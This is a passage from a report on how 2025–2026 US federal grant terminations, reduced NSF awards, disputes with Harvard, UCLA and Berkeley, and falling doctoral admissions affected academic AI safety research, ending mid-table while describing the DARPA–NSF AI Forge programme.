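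NSF began terminating grants on April 18, 2025, four days after officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, arrived at the agency. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* puts the first wave at about 430 grants worth $328 million. NSF said it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on DEI and misinformation. It argued that research on combating misinformation could be used to infringe Americans' free speech rights. The cancelled projects also covered deepfake detection, election security and the protection of computer-controlled physical systems.

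Before ending an award, NSF normally looks for evidence that the project has broken its terms, and the researcher can appeal. This time NSF told researchers that its decisions were final.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, had an NSF grant to study how to teach people about AI. NSF ended it more than a year early without an official explanation. She had three NSF grants and had thought this one was "totally safe". She suspected that the word "misinformation" in the project's abstract was the reason. If she was right, a safety researcher could lose a grant in the same way, since researchers who propose work on language models often list misinformation among the harms they hope to prevent. Fiesler's other grants may have reduced the harm, as second grants did for the biomedical laboratories that Tham and colleagues studied.

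NSF terminated over a thousand grants in two waves in April and another 344 on May 2, according to Michigan Public (2025). The agency announced the May terminations the same day the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half.

In October 2026 the legal group Democracy Forward obtained messages about grant terminations from Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate at NSF. On May 19, 2025, he wrote that the "WH" had just sent him "a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated". According to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026), the messages also suggest that he used a list from the Florida governor's office and recommended ending grants in programmes that Congress had required NSF to run.

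Three months before the messages came out, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress that the White House was not involved in which proposals NSF funds. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, accused him of trying to mislead Congress. The White House replied that Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He had also been discussing which proposals to fund, while Terrell's message was about ending existing grants. But the message is good evidence that someone in the White House helped choose which grants to end.

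The White House also said that DOGE had given agencies guidance on grants in line with the executive order on DEI. This makes it harder for NSF to defend its April 2025 position that its terminations did not violate the restraining order.

### Why the totals differ

As of May 21, 2025, NSF had listed 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* from COSSA, which represents social science associations. Nearly 200 of the grants belonged to Harvard, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). NSF ended those grants as part of a wider dispute with the university, regardless of their subject.

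Grant Witness's table of terminations by directorate adds up to only 1,043 grants worth $616 million. CISE, the computer science directorate, accounts for 85 of these grants, worth $44.6 million, or about 8% of the grants and 7% of their value.

Reinstatements explain part of the difference. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* reports that in late August 2025 Grant Witness listed 1,552 cancelled grants and another 417 as "possibly reinstated". Some universities had recovered grants by settling with the government or winning appeals, although NSF had said there would be no appeals. Courts had restored other grants, including University of California grants covered by a June injunction. Grant Witness leaves reinstated grants out of its totals for current losses.

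Grant Witness' *Methods* defines lost funding as the amount NSF had committed to a grant minus the amount it had already paid. A $600,000 grant that NSF ended after paying $400,000 counts as a $200,000 loss. NSF's $1.4 billion, by contrast, presumably includes money that universities had already received.

The directorate table is undated, which makes it harder to compare with other totals. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) put the lost funding at $692.96 million. By June the figure was $762.46 million. *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) attributes the increase partly to the project's having begun to measure each loss as of the moment NSF first disrupted the grant, and also mentions a new round of terminations. Both totals are higher than the table's $616 million, so the table may describe an earlier stage. The CISE figures are best read as a guide to computer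 science's share of the lost funding, and the true figures may be somewhat higher.

### Fewer new awards

NSF made 10,937 awards in fiscal 2024, 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), which uses Grant Witness data. The research money NSF committed fell from $8.3 billion in 2025 to $6.4 billion in 2026, or about 23%. The number of awards fell by 28% over the same period, so larger grants explain only a small part of the decline in awards.

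Congress held NSF's funding at the 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, so the drop in 2025 did not come from Congress. In spring 2025 NSF paused new awards while it reviewed its grants. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder 2026) reports that the agency has also lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. The loss of staff slows reviews, although an administration that wanted to spend the money could presumably have hired more people.

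*NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) gives figures for individual directorates up to July 5, 2026, nine months into the fiscal year. The table shows some of them alongside the Grant Witness termination counts.

| Directorate | Grants terminated | New awards by July 5, 2026 | Average by that date, fiscal 2021–2024 | Change in new awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
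| STEM Education | 417 | 45 | 500 | −91% |
| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 266 | 38 | 357 | −89% |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 30 | 550 | 1,350 | −59% |
| Computer science (CISE) | 85 | 474 | 838 | −43% |
| All of NSF | 1,043 | 2,179 | 5,865 | −63% |

Computer science did better than NSF as a whole, and its share of new awards rose from 14% to 22%. But CISE, NSF's computer science directorate, still made 364 fewer new awards than usual, more than four times the 85 grants it had lost to termination.

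CISE's shortfall had probably narrowed by the end of September. NSF made almost two-thirds of its 2026 awards after the July count, so the agency finished about 45% below its 2021–2024 average, compared with 63% in July. The mid-year figures are also approximate, because Grant Witness dates each award by the start of the project, according to its *Methods for Funding Curves*. Even if CISE made up half of its gap, computer scientists would have lost about twice as many grants in one year to the slowdown as to the terminations.

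The late rush did not help everyone. One university told Agarwal's organisation, the Association of American Universities, that its successful proposals now waited an average of 395 days for an award. At another, NSF told a researcher it would fund two proposals in spring 2025, but the money never came, and the researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member. Without them, the group could not take on the 10 to 12 undergraduates who usually collected its data. Some universities reported losing faculty to companies and to Europe, and many said their bridge funds were running out. The association lobbies for research universities and chose these examples to make its case, but they fit the NIH evidence on how quickly a funding gap drives staff away.

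NSF did increase one kind of support, graduate fellowships. It awarded 2,599 in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before and slightly more than the previous record. A fellowship can keep a doctoral student in a safety group whose professor has no grant, but it does not pay for postdocs, research engineers or much computing.

### The money NSF held back

AIP estimates that NSF left more than $1 billion unspent in fiscal 2026, and cites a New York Times figure of $1.4 billion. In an August budget document, the White House had expected NSF to carry $1.7 billion of research money into the next year.

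NSF has two years to spend its research appropriation, so the unspent money did not go back to the Treasury. The agency often carries some over, but rarely this much. A spokesperson said it had kept the funds "to invest in agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives." AIP also cites a Nature report that NSF was withholding about $1 billion for the Grand Research Challenges, a new initiative of Kratsios's office, which NSF describes as large bets on particular scientific goals.

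This is more a redirection than a cut, and a university group could in principle win some of the money back in a challenge. But researchers had planned on ordinary grants in 2026, and the challenges will fund subjects the government chooses. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) quotes Scott Delaney of Grant Witness as saying that in practice the shortfall "means fewer scientists doing less science".

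NIH spent its whole budget for outside research in 2026, about $34 billion, after a slow start. Noam Ross, who co-founded Grant Witness with Delaney, thinks the difference shows the importance of the restraints Congress writes into spending bills.

### A flat budget with less for computer science

Congress gave NSF's main research account $7,176.5 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Within that account, the budget for the Technology, Innovation and Partnerships directorate (TIP), set up in 2022 to turn research into usable technology, rose 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. About a third of that money went to TIP, and most of the rest went to polar programmes, support costs and an office that runs projects across several fields.

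Social science lost 40% of its budget, biology 27%, geosciences 22% and engineering 17%. The other two directorates, CISE and mathematical and physical sciences, each lost more than 5%. Together they must have lost less than the 16% average, because the other four all lost more. CISE's own cut was therefore probably between 5% and 16%. That is much smaller than its 43% shortfall in awards in July, which suggests that delay did more harm than the new division of the budget.

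Congress had tried to prevent the shift through the 2026 spending agreement, under which no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. Months after it passed, NSF cut the budgets of hundreds of programmes. According to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*, an internal memo told managers to withdraw recommended awards that were still waiting for approval, and added, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs" (principal investigators). A professor whose proposal had passed review could have kept promising places to students without knowing that the award had been withdrawn.

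NSF has not explained the cuts, but NSF sources suspected that the agency wanted the money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP initiative. X-Labs will pay each independent team of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs $10 million to $50 million a year. The contracts, which fall outside the rules for ordinary NSF grants, release money as a team reaches agreed milestones.

Universities are likely to get less from NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) than from the directorates that lost money. Universities receive about 80% of NSF's research and education funding, but the law reserved 41% of TIP's 2025 budget for small businesses. Widder has spent much of his career advocating for NSF and dislikes these changes, but his figures come from the agency's spending plan.

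### Was safety research a target?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the alignment, interpretability, robustness or AI evaluation grants that NSF has terminated, or of the new ones it has made since. It would be hard to produce one with a keyword search. "Alignment" also appears in grants on genetics and optics, "robustness" is common throughout engineering and statistics, and almost every education project includes an "evaluation". A search could also miss relevant grants, because many researchers who work on safe AI describe their work as verification, reliability or trust. Someone would have to read the abstracts, and would still miss grants that NSF had delayed or never made.

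Indirect evidence suggests that the administration did not target technical safety research. NSF cited DEI and misinformation in explaining the terminations, and neither DOGE's messages nor the descriptions of the cancelled grants single out alignment or interpretability. Computer science accounted for 8% of the terminations but about 14% of new awards in earlier years, so it lost fewer grants than its share of awards would predict.

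The administration's 2027 budget would also raise funding for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, by $16 million, to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). CAISI would study the abilities, weaknesses and security threats of American and foreign models. The increase would mostly build capacity inside government, partly through new federal jobs, and would not replace university grants.

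Research on how AI affects society was much more exposed to cuts. The NSF explicitly targeted misinformation research, and projects on deepfakes were among the first it cancelled. Studies of bias in AI systems could easily contain words from the DEI list. Companies do little of this research, so they were unlikely to replace the lost grants.

Researchers in alignment and interpretability probably lost funding mainly because NSF made fewer computer science grants overall. They may have done slightly better than average if NSF favoured AI in choosing grants. The least-studied safety subjects could still lose several of their few academic groups by chance in a bad year.

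### The administration's case

The administration says it is repairing a system that has become too cautious. A White House report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, sets out its plan for science, and in July 2026 Kratsios announced that agencies including NSF and NASA would spend $5 billion on AI for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told Congress there had been a "real decline" in grants for groundbreaking ideas and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. When lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants, he said he did not know the details.

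Brian Stone, who was running NSF while it had no permanent director, gave the fullest explanation in a letter to scientists that September. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) argues that companies and philanthropists now pay for more research and that NSF should adapt. Review panels can reject an unusual proposal because they cannot agree on it, so NSF will experiment with "Golden Tickets" that let one reviewer champion a project. Exceptional researchers will be able to request awards of five years or more, and those with an early idea will be able to submit a few pages for a quick decision. NSF will also use more prizes and milestone payments for clearly defined goals, and it promises to specify "the objective, never the method".

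Stone calls universities "indispensable", but he thinks some problems need full-time teams with engineers and close management. X-Labs are meant to fill that gap.

Some of this could help safety researchers. A five-year award would cover a whole doctorate, unlike a three-year grant. One enthusiastic reviewer might get a proposal on deceptive models funded even if a panel found the subject strange, as it might, since few academics study it. Large evaluation projects also need engineers, whom professors can rarely afford to employ for long. The complaint about cautious reviewers is not new; William Wulf made a similar one to Congress in 2005.

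But Wulf blamed the caution partly on a shortage of grants, which the administration has made worse. Longer awards also mean fewer awards unless the budget grows. Milestone payments, like DARPA's regular reviews under Tether, suit a benchmark or a software tool much better than a basic question such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

Most of the promised AI money is also for using AI in other sciences. The $5 billion would pay for research awards, scientific data and facilities. NSF announced in October that it wanted to "harness super intelligence to accelerate discovery" and would open an office to study how best to fund science. A university could receive a large grant to design new materials with AI without hiring anyone who works on AI safety. The money will also come from agencies' budgets, which could leave less for safety research.

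In August 2026, six weeks before the end of the fiscal year, NSF issued 12 calls for proposals worth over $1.5 billion. The calls gave ordinary researchers new opportunities to fund both basic research and work with practical uses. But a group that applied in the autumn would be unlikely to receive money before the middle of 2027, two years after the first wave of terminations.

### Political appointees and peer review

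In August 2025 Trump signed an executive order requiring senior appointees to review discretionary grants and agencies to favour institutions with lower indirect costs. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would give political appointees the power to approve grants and allow agencies to terminate active ones at any time based on agency priorities. The rule would also limit federal money for publication fees and international collaboration.

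Kratsios defended the change and said NSF would continue to choose grants on merit. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, objected, and the proposal drew more than 340,000 public comments. In November, NSF dropped its plan to align its own procedures with OMB's proposal (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*), but the proposal itself was still pending.

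The power to terminate grants would probably matter more to a safety group than the power to approve them. Appointees could not read thousands of technical proposals closely, and most would have no reason to object to a proposal on interpretability. But under the proposed rule, a four-year grant would be secure only while the agency's priorities stayed the same. A professor could no longer count on a grant outlasting the administration that awarded it, and might hire a postdoc for a year instead of taking on a doctoral student for five. Limits on international collaboration would also weaken something that helped protect American stem cell research after 2001.

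NSF has lost another check on political decisions. On April 25, 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets the agency's policy and approves its largest awards. The seats were still empty in July.

### Congress and the 2027 budget

Congress has protected NSF's total budget better than it has controlled how the agency spends it. In January 2026, Congress rejected the administration's proposed 57% cut. In April the administration proposed another cut, to $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027, almost 55% less than in 2026. NSF estimated that with this budget it could fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%.

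The budget request makes AI a priority, with $655.2 million for research, but that is less than NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025. NSF's technology directorate (TIP), which gained most from the changes in 2026, would lose 43% of its funding. The social science directorate, one of the few federal sources of money for studying how people use AI, would close.

Neither chamber has accepted the request. House appropriators proposed $7 billion, a 20% cut, and Senate appropriators proposed about $8.83 billion, slightly more than in 2026. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes other differences between the two bills. The Senate committee would keep the social science directorate and the overhead rates that universities negotiated for 2024. It would also require NSF to publish funding calls on time, and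 it criticises the agency for ignoring the limits on cuts to directorates. Its bill would not block the OMB rule. The House bill has fewer protections and leaves more to NSF's discretion.

Temporary funding runs out on December 11, 2026, and negotiations were still under way in late November. The two bills differ by $1.83 billion. The research money NSF committed fell by about the same amount between 2025 and 2026, although Congress had cut the agency's total budget by only about $300 million. NSF starts the year with more than $1 billion left over from the previous year. A high appropriation will therefore help university groups only if NSF spends it on grants they can win.

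## Federal conflicts with Harvard, UCLA and Berkeley

The Trump administration stopped research grants at three universities because of disputes with the universities themselves, whereas NSF chose most of the grants it terminated in 2025 by subject. The administration cut off more than $2.6 billion in research funding to Harvard in spring 2025 and suspended $584 million at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that July. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants worth nearly $21 million at the University of California, Berkeley. Within months of the Harvard and UCLA cuts, judges ordered the government to restore most of the money, but a year after the UCLA freeze, UCLA professors were still describing departures and late payments.

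### Why changing the subject does not help

A professor who loses a grant because of its subject can reword the next proposal or study something else, but neither helps when the government objects to how the university treats its students or reports its income. NSF terminated about 75% of its research grants at Harvard, according to *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, a Nature report reprinted in Scientific American. Cuts that large must have put grants in nearly every field at risk.

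A second grant also protects a laboratory less in a university-wide freeze than it protected the biomedical laboratories that Tham and colleagues studied, because all of a laboratory's federal grants can stop in the same week, even if they come from different agencies. The UCLA freeze covered grants from NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy.

Cuts to one university can also take funding from researchers elsewhere. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that the Harvard cuts ended funding for brain-mapping projects that involved several partners. A Harvard biologist was the primary investigator on one $3.3 million grant, and researchers at Princeton, Cambridge, the Allen Institute and Google shared the work.

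A university is better able than an individual professor to fight funding cuts. Harvard could pay for leading lawyers and temporarily cover most of its researchers' lost funding, and a single court ruling can restore hundreds of grants.

### Harvard

In April 2025 the administration demanded changes to Harvard's governance and policies. When Harvard refused, the government froze its research money. In mid-May agencies began terminating most of the university's federal grants. More than 100 researchers learned by email on a single Thursday that their projects had ended, Sundar reported in The Harvard Crimson. NSF alone ended nearly 200 projects, AERA reported.

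The government's main complaint was that Harvard had been slow to deal with antisemitism on campus. This is a legitimate federal concern, because Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars universities that take federal money from discriminating by race or national origin. Agencies can withdraw funding from a university that breaks the law, but only after following set procedures.

In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation for Harvard's refusal. She also found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). She ordered the government to resume all payments and permanently barred agencies from taking similar action against Harvard.

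The government appealed and changed its argument. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that at the hearing on October 5, 2026, the government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, barely mentioned antisemitism. He argued that the terminations were a contract dispute, which under the Tucker Act only the Court of Federal Claims can decide. He relied on a 2025 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote that district courts can hear challenges to an agency's policy documents but not to the termination of particular grants. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the university wanted an order against future retaliation, which the claims court cannot give, and was not asking for a refund.

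This matters to laboratories because it affects how soon their funding returns. Burroughs ordered payments to resume about four months after the terminations. If universities had to sue for compensation instead, they might win the money long after the staff had gone.

The three appeal judges seemed sceptical of the government's case. One of them, Sandra Lynch, pointed out that the administration had accused Harvard of indifference to antisemitism without an investigation or findings. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The Justice Department also sued Harvard over antisemitism in March 2026. A different judge threw out that case in August, and the department has appealed.

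Meanwhile, NSF was also withholding money less publicly. On April 9, 2026 it marked Harvard, Duke, Princeton and Yale in an internal database as "Future Awards to Organization on Hold". The office that finalises grants normally took ten days, but it had held 33 proposals from these universities and their collaborators for an average of 91 days. Reviewers and programme officers had already approved all 33. The four universities received 218 new NSF grants in 2024, but had received only 13 in fiscal 2026 by late May. Neither the four months left in the fiscal year nor NSF's sharp reduction in awards everywhere seems enough to explain the 94% drop.

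About 85% of the stalled proposals were in mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering. Several dealt with quantum information, which the administration has called a priority, so the hold probably had little to do with their subject matter. The White House denied acting against the four universities. On May 28, the day after Nature's report, NSF removed the note for Duke, Harvard and Yale, and released a few grants.

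None of the affected researchers who spoke to Nature had known about the hold. Payments on existing grants mostly continued, but one Yale-led programme on predicting pandemics was still waiting for more than $2 million due the year before. It had a continuing grant, which NSF pays in yearly instalments. Many of the programme's 40 members had left, and its leader expected to lay off its remaining Yale staff if the money did not come.

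### UCLA and *Thakur v. Trump*

On July 30, 2025, NSF sent UCLA's chancellor two form letters suspending its grants. Together, NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy froze about 800 grants worth $584 million. The government accused UCLA of allowing antisemitism, illegal affirmative action and "men to participate in women's sports". The chancellor, Julio Frenk, has denied the allegations. LAist's *Federal judge orders Trump administration to restore hundreds of UCLA research grants* describes the freeze as part of an effort to push the university into a $1 billion settlement.

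UCLA's researchers already had some legal protection because colleagues at other University of California campuses had sued. Neeta Thakur, a physician at UC San Francisco, had a $1.3 million grant from the Environmental Protection Agency to study how wildfire smoke affected emergency-room patients. The agency cancelled it in April 2025 with $700,000 unspent, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Thakur and other researchers filed a class action, *Thakur v. Trump*, on behalf of University of California scientists who had lost grants.

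In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Her main reasons were that the government had engaged in "quintessential viewpoint discrimination" by cancelling research over ideas it associated with DEI, and had probably broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to explain their decisions. Thousands of scientists had received a standard notice that their work no longer matched the agency's priorities (Science, 2025). Lin ordered NSF to restore 114 University of California grants and not to cancel others.

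When researchers asked Lin to apply the injunction to the UCLA freeze, government lawyers replied that NSF had suspended the grants, not terminated them, according to UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2025). Lin rejected this argument on August 12. *Federal Judge Orders UCLA Research Grants Reinstated*, by the researchers' law firm, Farella Braun + Martel, reports that she found a mass suspension with no end date indistinguishable from a termination. NSF had also failed to give a separate explanation for each grant.

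NSF restored the money the next day. The order covered about 300 grants worth $81 million, according to JNS, a news agency. Most of the frozen money came from other agencies, and Lin ordered its return in September. NSF-funded groups therefore went two weeks without payments, and many others went nearly eight weeks. In November she barred the government from suspending UCLA's research grants or threatening to do so.

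The original lawsuit is ongoing. CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agencies admitted screening University of California grants for words related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19. The researchers' lawyers call this proof that the government illegally cancelled nearly $2 billion in grants. None of those subjects is close to technical AI safety, which is consistent with the evidence that NSF did not target the field. But Thakur's case protects only University of California researchers, and a higher court could still overturn Lin's orders.

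### What UCLA did not get back

Some losses from the short freeze were permanent. Carrie Bearden, who studies brain changes linked to mental illness, said her graduate students and postdocs lost their salaries until the grants returned. In the Daily Bruin's *One year after $584 million federal funding freeze, UCLA research still recovering* (2026), she said many junior faculty had left because they did not think they could sustain their research, and that "people are still leaving now." Many laboratory animals died after experiments lost funding. Some researchers who had won NIH grants a year earlier were still waiting for the money.

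The mathematician Dimitri Shlyakhtenko was planning a three-month programme on electrochemistry when the freeze began, and it went ahead once the grant was restored. He thought a longer suspension could have stopped visiting professors from coming.

The newspaper doesn't say how many people left, and some might have gone anyway, since NSF was making fewer awards and hiring freezes had left fewer jobs. But Bearden's account is plausible given the NIH evidence that even short delays drive staff away. Young professors may still doubt that their next grant will last, even if a court restores the current one in two weeks.

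California might have replaced some of the federal money. The university sponsored a state bill for a $12 billion research bond, but the measure missed the deadline for the November 2026 ballot.

### Berkeley

In a letter to Berkeley dated April 13, 2026, NSF alleged that the leaders of 18 projects had failed to disclose foreign funding. Scientists who apply to NSF must disclose their other current and pending funding, including any from abroad, so that the agency knows who else is paying them and for what. Foreign funding does not disqualify them. Berkeleyside, the local news site that obtained the letter, reports that the projects included work on poison frogs, gene editing in crops and autonomous driving.

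Only one of the 18 cases involved China, and several of the researchers were baffled by the accusations. Markita Landry, a chemist about two-thirds of the way through a $600,000 grant, could not think of any connection to Britain, the country NSF had named in her case. Ari Krakowski, accused of hiding German funding, wondered whether NSF meant an earlier grant from an American foundation that might have received money from abroad.

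NSF wrote that Berkeley had ignored earlier concerns and that "opportunities to cure are not appropriate". It would not tell Berkeleyside what evidence it had. In late May the researchers were still working with university lawyers on documents they hoped would persuade NSF to reverse the suspensions. Many had already spent most of their grants, so the university probably stood to lose much less than $21 million. Berkeley had won $92 million from NSF in fiscal 2025.

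The government has reasons to worry about research security. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* draws on records of payments to American universities from organisations on government watch lists. The Education Department was already investigating foreign gifts to Berkeley, which had formed a multimillion-dollar partnership with Tsinghua University in China but said in 2025 that it was no longer active. In July 2026 NSF announced that it would ban all projects with certain Chinese institutions instead of approving them case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). In August the defense department demanded information about foreign collaborations from Berkeley and 29 other universities (Ruskin, 2026, *Trump's Department of War Orders Audit of Cal*).

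These concerns justify strict disclosure rules, but they explain the Berkeley suspensions less well, since almost none of the countries NSF named there were security threats. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) suggests that the agency was looking for a new way to punish a university whose faculty had beaten it in court. NSF had terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025 and then had to restore them under *Thakur v. Trump*. Two grants are weak evidence of a motive, and Ross's organisation, Grant Witness, campaigns for affected researchers. But NSF could easily answer the suspicion by publishing what it thinks the researchers failed to disclose.

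Ross also explains that the public can't see how often this happens because federal grant databases record only final actions. A suspension is not final, even if it has no end date, so a suspended grant can look active for years while nobody on the project gets paid. Grant Witness could add the Berkeley cases to its own database only because they had become known in other ways.

### AI safety groups on the three campuses

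Little public evidence connects these disputes to particular AI safety groups, but the groups may still have been affected, because the official records leave out suspensions. Their sources of funding give some idea of how exposed they were.

Through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, the National Science Foundation was funding a Harvard project called "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term". If NSF terminated three-quarters of its Harvard grants without regard to subject, this project had about a three in four chance of losing its grant. A terminated grant should have become eligible for payment again after the September ruling, about four months later, which is long enough for a student to change groups.

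Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who lead the Harvard interpretability study that Open Philanthropy funded directly, were in a safer position. Their two-year grant, listed by Good Ventures, began in early 2024 and should have lasted through the worst of the dispute. But in May 2025 the government also tried to stop Harvard from enrolling international students, and a private grant does not help a student who cannot get a visa. A district court blocked the move, and the government has appealed that ruling too.

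At UCLA, any interruption to the NSF-funded project on generative AI probably lasted about two weeks.

Berkeley is home to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment group founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Berkeleyside mentions one AI project among the 18 suspensions, on autonomous driving, and does not link it to CHAI. That project may still count as safety research, because NSF's definition included self-driving cars. CHAI's exposure to such suspensions depends on who pays its people. A student paid from a donor's grant would have kept a stipend, while one paid from an NSF grant might have lost it with little warning.

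### Fewer doctoral students

The disputes came as universities across the country were cutting doctoral places. *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* (Miller and Smith) reports autumn 2026 admissions at 55 members of the Association of American Universities. Figures for the previous autumn come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* and an NSF survey covered in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026).

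| Measure | Autumns compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral admissions, 55 research universities | 2025 and 2026 | −15% |
| Doctoral applications from abroad, same universities | 2025 and 2026 | −21% |
| Domestic doctoral applications, same universities | 2025 and 2026 | +3% |
| New doctoral students on temporary visas, science, engineering and health | 2024 and 2025 | −16% |
| New doctoral students in computing | 2024 and 2025 | −13% |
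| All doctoral students, science, engineering and health | 2024 and 2025 | +1% |

The last row shows total enrolment, which changes slowly. It reached a record 315,100 in 2025 because most of those students had started in earlier years.

Miller and Smith mainly blame uncertainty about federal funding. Their association lobbies for research universities, but the figures partly support them. More Americans applied, yet universities admitted fewer of them, so weak demand cannot be the whole explanation. Some universities now let departments admit students only if they can show that they have the money. Others have paused doctoral admissions altogether, and have turned away highly qualified applicants in fields including AI. Universities are also using bridge money to help students whose grants ended finish their degrees, which leaves fewer places for new students.

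Computer science shows a similar pattern. At 63 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025, to 1,446, which was still almost 18% more than in 2020. Applications from abroad to computing programmes had risen by 88% in three years, so demand was not the problem. Most applicants for autumn 2025 would have applied before Trump took office, and departments made their offers in spring 2025, while NSF was pausing new awards. A shortage of funded places, trouble with visas, or both could explain the fall.

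US graduate schools also received fewer applications from foreign students for autumn 2026 and made them fewer offers of admission, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026). This is likely to affect AI safety groups more than most, because about 64% of new computer science doctoral students in 2025 came from outside the United States. A doctorate takes five or six years on average, so the students missing from the 2026 intake would have finished in 2031 or 2032.

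The conflicts with Harvard, UCLA and Berkeley can explain only a small part of a fall across 55 universities. Not every university made cuts. The University of Arizona used its own money to keep doctoral admissions steady in 2026, according to Smith's article *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent*, from the university's research office.

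## AI Forge and the return of defense money, 2025–2026

In June 2026, while NSF was making far fewer awards, it and DARPA launched AI Forge, a programme to fund university research on interpretability, adversarial robustness and the control of AI systems. These are central topics in AI safety, and the programme covers several subjects that few academics study. But its projects last only a year, DARPA expects to fund just "several" of them annually, and the agency does not appear to have announced any awards by late November.

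### From the AI Action Plan to the launch

DARPA had never stopped funding AI. Its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts its AI spending since 2018 at more than $2 billion, including some work on explaining AI systems and showing that they are reliable. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a more specific programme, led by DARPA with NSF and CAISI, "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". NSF had started terminating grants on misinformation and diversity in April.

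In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 research challenges for universities to solve, although DARPA's descriptions of the workshop mention no university participants. DARPA published the challenges in *AI Forge* on June 1 and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. Nearly 130 replied, which DARPA took as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". Some of that demand probably came from the shortage of NSF grants, and universities could reply without committing to anything.

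The case for the programme is that companies build AI for speed and usefulness, while the military needs systems it can trust under attack. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) argues that "the market will not solve this organically". Marge manages AI Forge, so he has an interest in making this argument, but academics in NSF's earlier safety programme also thought companies gave safety too little priority. The argument is less convincing for interpretability, which is already one of the largest areas of academic safety research, than for controlling untrustworthy models, which very few conference papers address.

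### How a university wins a project

DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, which is in charge of AI Forge, has the same name as the office that funded the first big AI laboratories in the 1960s. At the earlier office, a programme manager could fund a team for several years after convincing two superiors. AI Forge instead works through a forum of universities, companies and government agencies. A nonprofit called Riverside Research administers the forum, and DARPA leads its governing council, with NSF as co-lead. AI companies and national security agencies each have an advisory board.

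GovSignals, which runs the forum's website, explains the selection process in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research sends out a call, and each interested university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge. The council invites the most promising teams to a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and the teams later demonstrate their results to the council. New calls should follow about every six months.

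Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, so Carnegie Mellon, which leads the world in ETO's count of AI safety articles, can submit no more than a university with one interested professor. Researchers can also join another university's team, which eases the limit. Even so, if all 129 institutions on the forum's list in late August applied and the council chose five, only about 4% would succeed.

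The list included Harvard, UCLA and Berkeley, so their disputes with the administration had not kept them out of the forum. It also included Yale, whose new NSF awards had been on hold that spring. Stanford, Princeton and Duke were missing.

### A large grant for one year

In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) told universities to expect awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year. The cap for the first cycle was $1.5 million. These terms differ sharply from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the programme that NSF ran with Open Philanthropy's money.

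| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum award | $800,000 or $1.5 million, depending on the project's size | $1.5 million, with computing on top |
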